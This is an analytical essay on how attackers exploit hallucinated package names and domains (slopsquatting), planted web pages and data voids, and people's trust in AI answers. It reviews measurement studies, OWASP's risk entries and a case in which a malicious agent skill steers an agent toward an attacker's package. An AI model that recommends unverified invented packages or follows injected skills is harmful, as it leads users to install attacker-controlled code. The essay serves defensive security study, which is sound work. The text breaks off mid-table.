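# How attackers exploit predictable AI errors and the trust people place in AI answers

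## Reliance on AI answers and why models invent things

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Most hallucinations waste the reader's time or cause some embarrassment. A few are a security problem because they refer to something an attacker can register, such as the name of a software package or the address of a website, before a reader follows the advice.

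Python programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from a public store called PyPI by typing a one-line command that contains the package's name. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Lanyado, March 2024) describes how models recommended a package named "huggingface-cli" that did not exist. At first, programmers who followed the advice got an error message. Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, then registered the name and uploaded an empty package under it. After that, anyone who followed the same advice installed whatever Lanyado had chosen to upload. The package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. To account for downloads by automated scanners, Lanyado uploaded a second package under a nonsense name and compared the two. An Alibaba research project had included the invented name in its installation instructions.

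The download count does not show how many people got the name from a model. According to a 2024 news report in the AI Incident Database, the real huggingface-cli tool comes in a package with a different name, so some people may have guessed the package name wrong on their own or copied the mistake from someone else's page. For all of them, a previously harmless error became one that attackers could exploit, even though the model had not changed.

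### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Most of the terms for how people rely on AI come from engineers and psychologists who studied autopilots and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse. In their account, misuse shows up as failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is caused mostly by false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, illustrated misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

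Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. The two often go together, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, and a programmer with a deadline may run a command from a model they half distrust. In this literature, calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust and leads to misuse, while too little trust leads to disuse. A person with calibrated trust relies on the system as much as its reliability for the task warrants.

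Lee and See added that trust should be specific. A person whose trust has high functional specificity judges separately how far to trust each of the system's functions. With a coding assistant, that would mean one level of trust for the structure of a program and another for the names of the packages it imports. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next.

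Research on language models still uses the term overreliance but defines it somewhat differently from paper to paper. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) follows the usual definition, which is "the acceptance of incorrect AI system output" or the handing over of a decision that the system should not make. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it by conduct, as relying on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Someone who installs a suggested package without checking it, and happens to get a real and safe one, has overrelied by the second definition but not the first. Both definitions matter for security, because attackers depend on habits that people formed while nothing went wrong. A workable definition is therefore accepting an AI output that the person should have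 rejected or checked.

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "calibration" for a property of the model alone. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. The paper reproduces measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour through rewards, and less closely afterwards.

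People can misjudge how much to trust even a well-calibrated model, because they see only its text unless someone designs a way to show them its probabilities. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that comparing a model's confidence with the quality of its output is often not enough to judge the risk of overreliance, and that researchers have to observe what people do, as experiments on checking behaviour have begun to do. Conversely, a badly calibrated model does little damage to a person who looks up every name before using it.

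Nearly all of the older literature treats failure as an accident, such as a malfunctioning instrument, a false alarm or an overloaded operator who stops watching. Lee and See observe that automation "lacks intentionality" and reflects only its designers' purposes. In their model, people base their trust on how well the system performs, how it works and what its designers built it to do. None of these covers a third party who has studied the system's faults and stands to profit from them.

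### Why models produce plausible falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour, often to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that each stage contributes to hallucination for a different reason.

Their argument about pretraining goes by way of a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors drawn at random, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

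error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between the share of probability that the model places on statements above the threshold and the share that the training text places on them. Both subtracted terms tend to be small. A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because wherever δ is larger a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text. What remains is the first term. If a model cannot tell true statements of some kind from plausible false ones, it will write false ones. The proof assumes training text without any errors, and real text, which contains errors to copy, should make matters worse.

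Facts that follow no pattern are hard for models. One person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's right because many pages repeat it, but it may get a birthday wrong if the date appears only in a single obituary. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models handle concepts that do not exist, likewise describes it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it.

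Package names fit this account fairly well. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was asked for packages to work with a set of weather-forecasting tools and listed both real and invented ones. According to the paper, the model knows about packages but doesn't reliably distinguish valid names from merely plausible ones. Some models do this better when asked directly. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four recognised their own inventions with an accuracy above 75%, while CodeLlama tended to call almost everything valid. A model can thus write a name that it would reject if asked about it, which agrees with Kalai and colleagues'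 view that producing valid output is harder than judging it.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Post-training could move models some way in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues think it hasn't done so enough because of how developers score models. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average and abstaining is worth zero, so a model tuned to score well will always guess. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined worked like this, and the tenth gave only partial credit for abstaining.

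They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain. Human preferences can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that people who rate answers for use in training often favour confident, fluent ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. These arguments about incentives explain why guessing is rewarded, but not how much of a particular model's hallucination comes from scoring and how much from pretraining.

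### Why the same invention comes back

An error is of little use to an attacker unless it recurs, and the statistical argument for why models invent things doesn't by itself imply that they will repeat the same inventions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Invented software package names are often more consistent. Spracklen and colleagues found that many reappeared every time they repeated the same question.

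The likely reason is that package names follow patterns, unlike birthdays. A model writes one fragment of text at a time, choosing each according to its probability. If it doesn't know a birthday, the probability is spread over hundreds of dates, none much more likely than the rest. For a package name, the task, the product the programmer mentioned and the usual way of naming such tools may all lead to the same string, which then gets most of the probability whether or not a package by that name exists. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) gives a clear example from Go, a programming language whose packages are often hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The models in that study had learned to give GitHub addresses, but more than half of the ones they produced pointed to projects that did not exist.

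Different models can also invent the same name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests two possible mechanisms. The first is that developers train their models on much the same public text, in which tutorials often call a package by an informal name, or by the name of a module inside it, instead of the name the store lists. The "huggingface-cli" case looks like an example of this. The second is that models overextend a convention, applying a naming scheme that is correct in one setting to names that nobody can install. For the two models whose inventions overlapped most, Churilov could not tell whether the cause was shared training text or convergent naming habits. Neither mechanism can fully explain invented names, since most of the names that Spracklen and colleagues collected came from only one model.

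Simpler explanations account for only some of the invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues expected many to belong to packages that their owners had deleted, but only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names did. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages, which the models had offered for the wrong language, and 13.4% were a character or two off a real name. Near-misses were more common among the names that models share. Of 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 were a single edit away from the name of a registered package.

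### Registries, domains and search-backed answers

A package registry is a public store from which a programmer's tools install code by name. PyPI serves Python and npm serves JavaScript, and together they hold millions of packages. An unclaimed name generally goes to whoever registers it first. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can register one and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. The install command sends the name to the registry, fetches the package and any others it depends on, and may run code from it immediately. If nobody has registered the name, the command stops with an error, but a successful install does not show that the package is safe. Outsiders cannot register some names, because organisations can own a prefix on npm, PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and the registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves certain prefixes for large companies.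 Go has no central registry, and Lanyado found that many invented Go packages pointed to domains or user accounts that already belonged to someone.

A domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site, works on a similar principle. One organisation keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com or .org, and firms called registrars sell the names, usually for a modest yearly fee. The buyer of an ordinary .com name need not prove any connection with a company whose name it resembles, though a trademark owner can dispute the registration afterwards. The buyer chooses which server answers at the address and controls every page under it. The buyer can also get the certificate that lets browsers set up an encrypted connection, since a basic certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain. If a model invents a page on a bank's real domain, an outsider normally can't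 claim it, and the reader gets an error message. But anyone can buy an invented domain that nobody owns. Owners also let registrations lapse, so an address that was correct in the training text may later belong to somebody else.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Spracklen and colleagues describe the general technique, retrieval-augmented generation, as enriching a prompt with information from an outside source such as the web or a database. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries and gets back a ranked list of pages. It copies text from some of those pages into the model's input, and the model uses that text to compose an answer, usually with links. This helps with facts that the model never learned, but it makes the answer depend on the ranking. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, explain that search engines estimate statistically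 which page will satisfy the searcher, using signals such as a page's title and text, the wording of links and the behaviour of earlier users. These signals measure relevance and popularity far better than truth. Even with an ordinary list of results, fewer than 3% of queries on Microsoft's search engine Bing led anyone to the second page, and a search-backed answer may rest on a handful of pages that the reader never opens.

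Search rankings are easiest to influence when there are few relevant pages to rank. Golebiewski and boyd use the term data void for a search term on which the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. The first page of results for its name consisted mostly of automatically generated listings. Someone could get new pages onto that first page fairly easily by including the town's name and taking a few routine steps to improve their ranking. A data void can also appear suddenly when a news event leads people to search for a place that almost nobody had looked up the day before. In a later edition of their report, Golebiewski and boyd called data voids "a security vulnerability".

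They were writing about lists of links, where a searcher can at least see that the results are thin. A chatbot can write an equally smooth paragraph from one new page or a hundred established ones. A model is also most likely to invent things about rare subjects when it answers from memory, so web search may find the fewest reliable pages on the subjects where the model most needs them.

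## What an opponent changes in the question of how far to trust a model

Researchers who study trust in automation mostly ask how often a machine fails and whether its operators know. Security engineers also have to ask who would profit from a failure. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), explained the difference using cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other. Although these protocols often consist of only two to five messages, researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones, in one case seventeen years after the publication of a protocol that Needham had helped to design. Anderson and Needham blamed an opponent who can alter messages at will. A network under such a person's control gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted this with the everyday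 problem of programming "Murphy's" computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes as making a program work despite random errors and mistakes.

A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the cash card so that its machines could work offline at night. Nothing tied the PIN to the account, and a criminal with a card encoder found that he could write someone else's account number onto his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He didn't have to break the encryption. A worn or faulty card would almost never have produced that combination by chance, so the bank would have learned very little about the flaw from years of normal use.

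Writers on AI often make the same distinction between safety and security. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for resisting intentional attacks. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental damage. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To prevent that, the sender needs an authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Checking whether a software package suggested by a model exists is more like using a checksum. It catches a name the model made up, but only until somebody registers that name.

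Invented names don't fit neatly into either safety or security. An attacker deliberately exploits an error the model makes by accident, arguably without attacking the system's "data, algorithms, or operations", which Lin and colleagues' definition of security covers. They do note elsewhere in the paper that adversaries might exploit a predictable flaw that began as a safety problem. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) adds that measures that reduce accidental harm can still leave clear gaps in protection against adversaries.

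This opponent is weaker than Anderson and Needham's, though. Someone who registers an invented package name can't change what the model writes or choose who will ask for it. In Churilov's account, the attacker queries models as any customer can and registers packages, but does not retrain a model, break into its developer's systems or have privileged access to the victim's computer.

### The argument, premise by premise

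The argument that accuracy alone cannot settle how far to rely on a model has five premises:

1. Advice on calibrated trust tells people to fit their reliance to a system's measured reliability.
2. Some of a model's errors recur, and outsiders can act on them.
3. Outsiders who do so raise the cost of an error without changing the error rate.
4. The user sees no sign of it.
5. The opponent adapts to whatever people check.

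Good advice on trusting a model is already based on more than measured reliability. Lee and See's definition of trust includes having something to lose, and official guidance often sorts tasks by what is at stake. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for example, lists drafting generic text among the safer uses of a language model and code deployment and security configuration among the riskier ones. It recommends human review of high-impact outputs and warns that models are susceptible to manipulation. The premise is therefore a simple version of the advice, which people follow when they trust a tool because it is usually right. But sorting tasks by their stakes only works if people know the stakes. Adding a small package to a hobby project looks trivial, and it is as long as a wrong package name produces only an error message.

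Outsiders can't exploit most recurring errors, such as a wrong birthday or sum, but they can register package names and web addresses that a model tends to invent. These usually go to whoever claims them first, and finding out which ones a model tends to invent is cheap. Churilov estimated that a survey on the scale of that study, which collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models, would cost an attacker about $1,160 in fees to model providers. An attacker who plants a false page has to predict which questions people will ask and which of them have few good pages to answer them, but doesn't need the model to repeat an invention of its own.

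Whether an attack changes a model's error rate depends on the method. If an attacker registers an invented package name, the model keeps writing that name as often as before, and only the consequences change. The measured error rate may even fall, because researchers generally count a package name as invented only if the registry has no such package, so a name can drop out of the count once an attacker registers it. Churilov avoided this by comparing each package's creation date with the time the model wrote the name. A planted page does add errors, because the model may now give a false answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly or declined. But these errors may affect only a few questions that a general accuracy test is unlikely to include.

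A user has little chance of spotting an invented name that an attacker has registered from the answer alone, since the text is the same before and after the registration. Installation no longer fails, so it doesn't reveal the error. Research on persuasive explanations suggests that reading the answer more closely may not help much. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 participants AI recommendations with explanations that varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations. The misleading ones worked best when the task was hard and when they resembled an expert's writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Trust depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over little from one task to the next, although repeatedly detecting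 bad explanations gradually lowered it.

That experiment measured people's reported trust and assumed that the attacker controls the explanation. An attacker who registers a package that a model invented doesn't control the explanation, but may not need to, because the model can supply a fluent one itself. People can also check for signs outside the answer. A package may be only a few days old, and a search-backed answer usually links to the page it relied on.

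Opponents may plausibly adapt to checks, but there is less direct evidence of this in this setting. An attacker who registers a package name defeats a check that the name exists, even without knowing about the check. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on a programmer's own machine, gives an idea of how much such a check can miss. Its software flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions. About half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI. The rest did exist and were flagged only because a classifier rated their registry details as suspicious. Some of these were probably innocent, since one belongs to a Mozilla project. The study does not show that anyone registered the names in response to models or checks. Better evidence for adaptation comes from the history of security in general. Anderson and Needham observed that designers can always test a protocol for familiar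 mistakes, but that every so often someone finds a new one.

The conclusion still holds after these corrections, because it requires only that outsiders can make some errors much more harmful while accuracy stays the same, or nearly the same. People may not learn this from experience because they get no warning and the opponent adapts. For example, a programmer who has safely installed fifty suggested packages has good evidence of the model's accuracy but very little evidence about who will own the next package name it invents.

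### A worked example

A short calculation shows how few errors an attacker needs to control. Suppose that a person can either use an answer as it stands or check it first, and that the check catches every error. Relying on the answer unchecked is the cheaper choice if

e[(1 − s)l + sL] < c

where e is the model's error rate, s is the share of those errors that an attacker controls, l is the loss from an ordinary error, L is the loss from an attack and c is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the average loss per unchecked answer.

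The numbers that follow are invented. The model names a wrong package 4% of the time. The programmer loses 2 minutes to an ordinary wrong name and 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks, to an attack. Checking an answer takes 1 minute. With no attacker, the average loss per unchecked answer is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 minutes, so checking takes more than twelve times as much time as it saves. It would save time overall only if the model were wrong more than half the time.

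With an attacker, checking pays once

s > (c/e − l)/(L − l) = (25 − 2)/(10,000 − 2) ≈ 0.23%

| Share of errors an attacker controls | Average loss per unchecked answer (minutes) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | Rely |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | Rely |
| 0.23% | 1.00 | About equal |
| 1% | 4.08 | Check |
| 10% | 40.07 | Check |

At the threshold, the attacker controls about one error in 435, which is roughly one answer in 11,000. The model's accuracy is 96% in every row.

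A more accurate model raises the threshold only in proportion to the drop in errors. Halving the error rate to 2% raises it to about 0.48%. If attackers controlled every error, relying on the model without checking would make sense only if it were wrong less than once in 10,000 answers. The calculation for planted pages is similar, except that they add errors instead of taking over existing ones. With the same numbers, checking would become worthwhile once planted falsehoods appeared in about one answer in 11,000, which would lower the model's accuracy from 96% to 95.99%.

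The result depends heavily on how much time is lost to an attack. If an attack led to a loss of 500 minutes instead of 10,000, the threshold would be about 4.6%. Nobody has a good real-world value for s. Churilov found that about 1% of invented names were registered within six months, but that figure counts names, not how often models write them, and it includes registrations by people who may have meant no harm.

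The assumption of a perfect check matters too. Suppose the programmer only looks up whether the package exists, and this catches every ordinary error but no name that an attacker has registered. The check then saves at most 0.08 minutes per answer, so it is never worth the minute it takes, however large the attacker's share becomes. Relying on the answer is still unwise, so the programmer should either use a different check, such as finding out who publishes the package, or do without the package.

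### Objections

The formula is an ordinary comparison of expected costs, and anyone who already decides that way can add the attacker to it. The difficulty is estimating the attacker's share. A weather forecaster can use past records because rain doesn't respond to forecasts, but attackers respond to what users do. If most people install suggested packages without checking them, registering invented names becomes more profitable and the share of dangerous errors is likely to rise. If nearly everyone checks, attacks stop being profitable, the share falls, and each person has a reason to stop checking. Years without an attack may therefore mean only that attacking was not yet worthwhile. The share can also rise quickly, since registering a name takes minutes.

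Search spam and phishing raised much the same problem long before chatbots did. Spammers publish pages designed to rank high in search results, and phishers send messages that lead people to fake sites. A planted source is close to search spam, and much of what search companies have learned about ranking should carry over. The differences are of degree, though some matter. A phisher has to contact the victim, and both people and mail filters can learn to distrust messages from strangers. When an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, the victim asks the question and a tool the victim chose supplies the name. The attacker, as Churilov points out, never has to interact with the victim. A chatbot also usually gives one answer instead of a list of results. And if several models invent the same package name, a single registration can reach the customers of rival companies.

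Many security specialists would object to putting the burden on the user at all. Steve Wilson founded the list of risks for language-model applications at OWASP, a non-profit whose rankings of software risks are widely used. He argues that people securing AI systems have to assume "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what the systems can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026). The list's 2026 edition tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it (quoted in Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026).

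The formula supports this position, because designers can change the damage from an attack and the time a check takes far more than users can. If a coding tool tests new packages in an isolated environment, where a malicious one does 100 minutes of damage instead of 10,000, the threshold in the example rises from 0.23% to about 23%. If software does a fully effective check in three seconds, checking saves more time than it takes even with no attacker. People also have sensible reasons to ignore security advice that takes more of their time than it saves.

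But a tool's designer who takes on this burden still has to choose which of the model's outputs to let through unchecked, and can make the same mistake of going by accuracy. The designer also can't intervene once someone uses an answer outside the system, for example by dialing a false customer-service number that a chatbot gave them.

### From "overreliance" to "misinformation"

OWASP's list shows a similar shift of attention from the user to the system. OWASP (2023) listed "Overreliance" ninth among ten risks and described it as systems or people depending too much on language models without oversight. The full entry, OWASP's *LLM09*, already included a developer who trusts a model's suggestion of a non-existent package and ends up with a malicious one in the company's software. In another scenario, a malicious actor feeds misleading information to a model that a news organisation uses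 to write articles. The remaining scenarios, such as accidental plagiarism, involve no attacker.

The 2025 edition kept the entry in ninth place but renamed it *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*. OWASP defines the vulnerability as false or misleading output that appears credible, and calls overreliance a "related issue" that makes the damage worse. The package scenario now gives more detail about the attackers, who experiment with popular coding assistants, note which package names the assistants commonly invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. In another scenario, a company offers an inaccurate medical chatbot, harms people and loses a lawsuit. OWASP says this one needs no attacker, so the category still includes both accidents and attacks.

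OWASP published the current edition in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry on misinformation now covers any wrong, partial, unfounded or misleading output believable enough to sway a person, an automated process or an agent (a model that carries out steps itself). The definition no longer requires a person to trust the output too much, because a program acting on it is enough.

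Misinformation also rose from ninth place to seventh. Invicti, a security software company, explains that OWASP for the first time combined its vote of practitioners (three quarters of the ranking) with incident data (one quarter). The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap for any entry. This suggests that practitioners underestimate how often wrong answers do harm. The category includes ordinary mistakes, so we can't tell from the ranking how often an attacker was behind the wrong answers.

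The distinction between accident and attack also matters when choosing defences. The 2025 entry first recommends retrieval-augmented generation from trusted external databases, and the 2026 edition recommends grounding outputs in authoritative and current sources. Both should reduce invented answers. But a system that retrieves pages from the open web also lets outsiders put false statements into its answers, unless it can identify trustworthy sources.

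### Boundaries with other attacks

Attackers exploit predictable errors and people's trust in AI answers in two main ways. They can register a package or domain name that models tend to make up. Registering invented package names is usually called slopsquatting. They can also plant a page or document for models to find and repeat. In both cases the attacker changes something the model's answer refers to or draws on, rather than the model itself. Several other attacks look similar, and the boundaries are not always clear.

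Typosquatting means registering a name that people tend to type by mistake for a real one. Churilov distinguishes it from slopsquatting because the developer makes the mistake, rather than the model. Invented names that are also likely typing errors are hard to classify. More than half of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented are one edit away from a registered package, so one registration could catch both people who mistype the real name and people who copy the invented one from a model. The registry entry alone would not show which group the owner was targeting. Counting names within two edits would blur the boundary further, since that covers 81 of the 104. Churilov considers this figure uninformative, however, because PyPI and npm together hold about five million names, and so many names are within two edits of one of them.

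Dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021, exploits software that looks for packages in both a company's private store and a public registry. An outsider registers the name of an internal package on the public registry, and a badly configured installer fetches the outsider's version. The name is real, and the error lies in the installer's configuration. The case is harder to classify when a model suggests a real internal name to someone whose installer looks only in the public registry. The model did not invent the name, but it is unclaimed there, as an invented name would be. Churilov's method would count it as a hallucination because it tests names only against public registries.

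Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns. OWASP's 2025 definition covers the manipulation of data for pretraining, for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or for embedding, which turns text into numbers that a system can search. Because it includes embedding, the category can also cover documents that a company stores for its chatbot to look up. A planted page normally works without any of this training, since the model reads it while composing an answer and may answer differently once the page disappears. But if a developer later collects the page as training text, the model may repeat the falsehood without searching. When deciding what to check, it helps to know whether a false statement reached the model through retrieval or through training, because removing the page corrects only errors that come from retrieval.

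In prompt injection, an attacker's input changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, for instance by posing as an instruction. A planted source can instead consist entirely of ordinary false claims, which the model treats as information. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security training company SecureFlag, makes a similar distinction. It counts false statements that attackers induce with ordinary-looking claims as misinformation, but treats prompt injection and data poisoning as separate risks when they are the underlying cause.

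*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes an attack that falls between prompt injection and slopsquatting. The attacker supplies a malicious "skill", an add-on for an AI agent, to make the agent recommend a package of the attacker's choice. If nobody had registered that package before the attacker did, as in slopsquatting, the paper calls the result a targeted package hallucination. But the attacker causes the model to suggest the name and does not have to predict it, so the attack could work even on a model that never invents package names on its own. It therefore belongs with prompt injection, and its frequency cannot be estimated from how often models invent names unprompted.

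## Invented package names: how often they appear, recur and get registered

Lanyado made the first estimates of how often models invent package names. In 2023, while working at the security company Vulcan Cyber, Lanyado put 457 programming questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and almost 30% of the answers included at least one invented package. In a follow-up in March 2024, Lanyado tested four models using 47,803 "how to" questions covering five programming languages. The software that relayed the questions told each model to admit when it did not know the answer, which Lanyado expected to reduce inventions. Even so, the rate was 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 24.2% for GPT-4, 29.1% for Cohere's Coral and 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro.

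To see how often the same names came back, Lanyado picked 20 questions that had produced an invented package at the first attempt and asked every model each question 100 times. Between 13.6% (GPT-3.5) and 24.2% (Coral) of the inventions were repetitive, though Lanyado's post defines that measure only loosely. The four models had 215 invented names in common.

This work led Lanyado to create the empty "huggingface-cli" package in December 2023, and Alibaba's instructions referred to it by February 2024, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Lanyado's figure is more than 30,000 downloads, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives more than 15,000 between December and March.

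The practice got its name, "slopsquatting", in 2025. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket on 8 April, credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word and Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package-tracking service Ecosyste.ms, with spreading it. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output. A few days later, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted Nesbitt's definition, in which a model invents a name "and a bad actor registers it maliciously" (Willison (2025)). Lanyado's harmless package was not slopsquatting by that definition, although broader usage ignores the motive. The choice of definition affects counts, because a registry's records show that somebody took a name but seldom why.

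### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial GPT models from OpenAI and 13 open models that anyone can download. Half of the prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Each of the 16 models answered 19,200 prompts about Python, and 14 of them also answered 19,200 about JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

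A program's import statements don't reliably show which packages it needs, because they name modules, the parts inside a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. Spracklen and colleagues therefore used install commands when a model wrote them, which happened in about 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code required and which packages would help with the original task. They checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024 and counted the missing ones as invented.

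The models mentioned 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. Rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for the smallest CodeLlama model in JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the count would have missed any invented names that someone had already registered.

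Spracklen and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Python, 5.76% and 4.05%, are four to six times lower than Lanyado's. Much of the gap may arise because they report the share of mentioned packages that are invented, while Lanyado's figures, as The Register describes them, are the share of answers containing an invented package. If each answer mentions five packages, and each package has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 23% of answers will contain at least one invented package (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Lanyado's questions also covered Go and .NET, where all the models invented many names.

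Every model invented more packages at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next piece of text. At the maximum setting, the rate of invented packages reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5, and the open models named more invented packages than real ones. In Python, all 16 models also had higher rates on questions and packages that had become popular within the previous year. Models that drew on a wider range of packages tended to invent more, whereas the GPT models mostly kept to a smaller set of well-known ones.

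### What the ten-repeat test measured

To test whether the invented names were random errors, Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled 500 prompts that had produced an invented package in the main experiment and repeated each one ten times. Most of the original invented names either reappeared all ten times (43%) or never (39%). In total, 58% reappeared more than once, which implies that about 15% reappeared two to nine times and about 3% exactly once.

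The 43% is a share of the names that a model had already invented once, not a share of all its answers. If a model invents a package in one answer out of twenty, names that return every time would affect only about 2% of questions.

Sampling prompts in this way also favours persistent names, because a name that a model writes nine times in ten is much more likely to turn up in the first round than one it writes one time in ten. But an attacker who collects names from a model gets a sample with the same bias, so the conditional figure is a reasonable guide to how many of those names would come back if the same question were asked again.

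Real users would probably see less repetition because they don't ask each other's questions word for word, as the researchers did. The temperature settings may also have increased repetition. In the main experiment, the models generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the two follow-up questions about packages at 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. Spracklen and colleagues list no separate settings for the repeat test. If they kept the same ones, some of the names that returned ten times out of ten might have returned less often at the temperatures of 0.7 to 1 that most models use by default.

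Even so, another of their experiments suggests that the persistence is real. They restricted four models to their more probable choices, which should make invented names rarer if those names come mostly from improbable choices. Instead, the rate rose by 1.16% on average. So in many cases, the invented name is the model's most probable choice.

Models tended to repeat their own invented names but not each other's. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though some of the models were closely related, including three GPT models and four based on CodeLlama. This suggests that an attacker who studied one model would learn fairly little about the others.

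### Five models from 2026

Churilov tested five newer models on the same prompts between 22 and 28 April 2026 and published a thoroughly revised fourth version of the paper in November. The models come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and only DeepSeek's is open. Each model answered each prompt once, giving 199,840 answers in total, so the study does not measure how often a model repeats an answer when given the same prompt again.

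Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements and looked each up in the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds of checks, at least 12 hours apart. A package that someone created after the model generated its name still counted as invented.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
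|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
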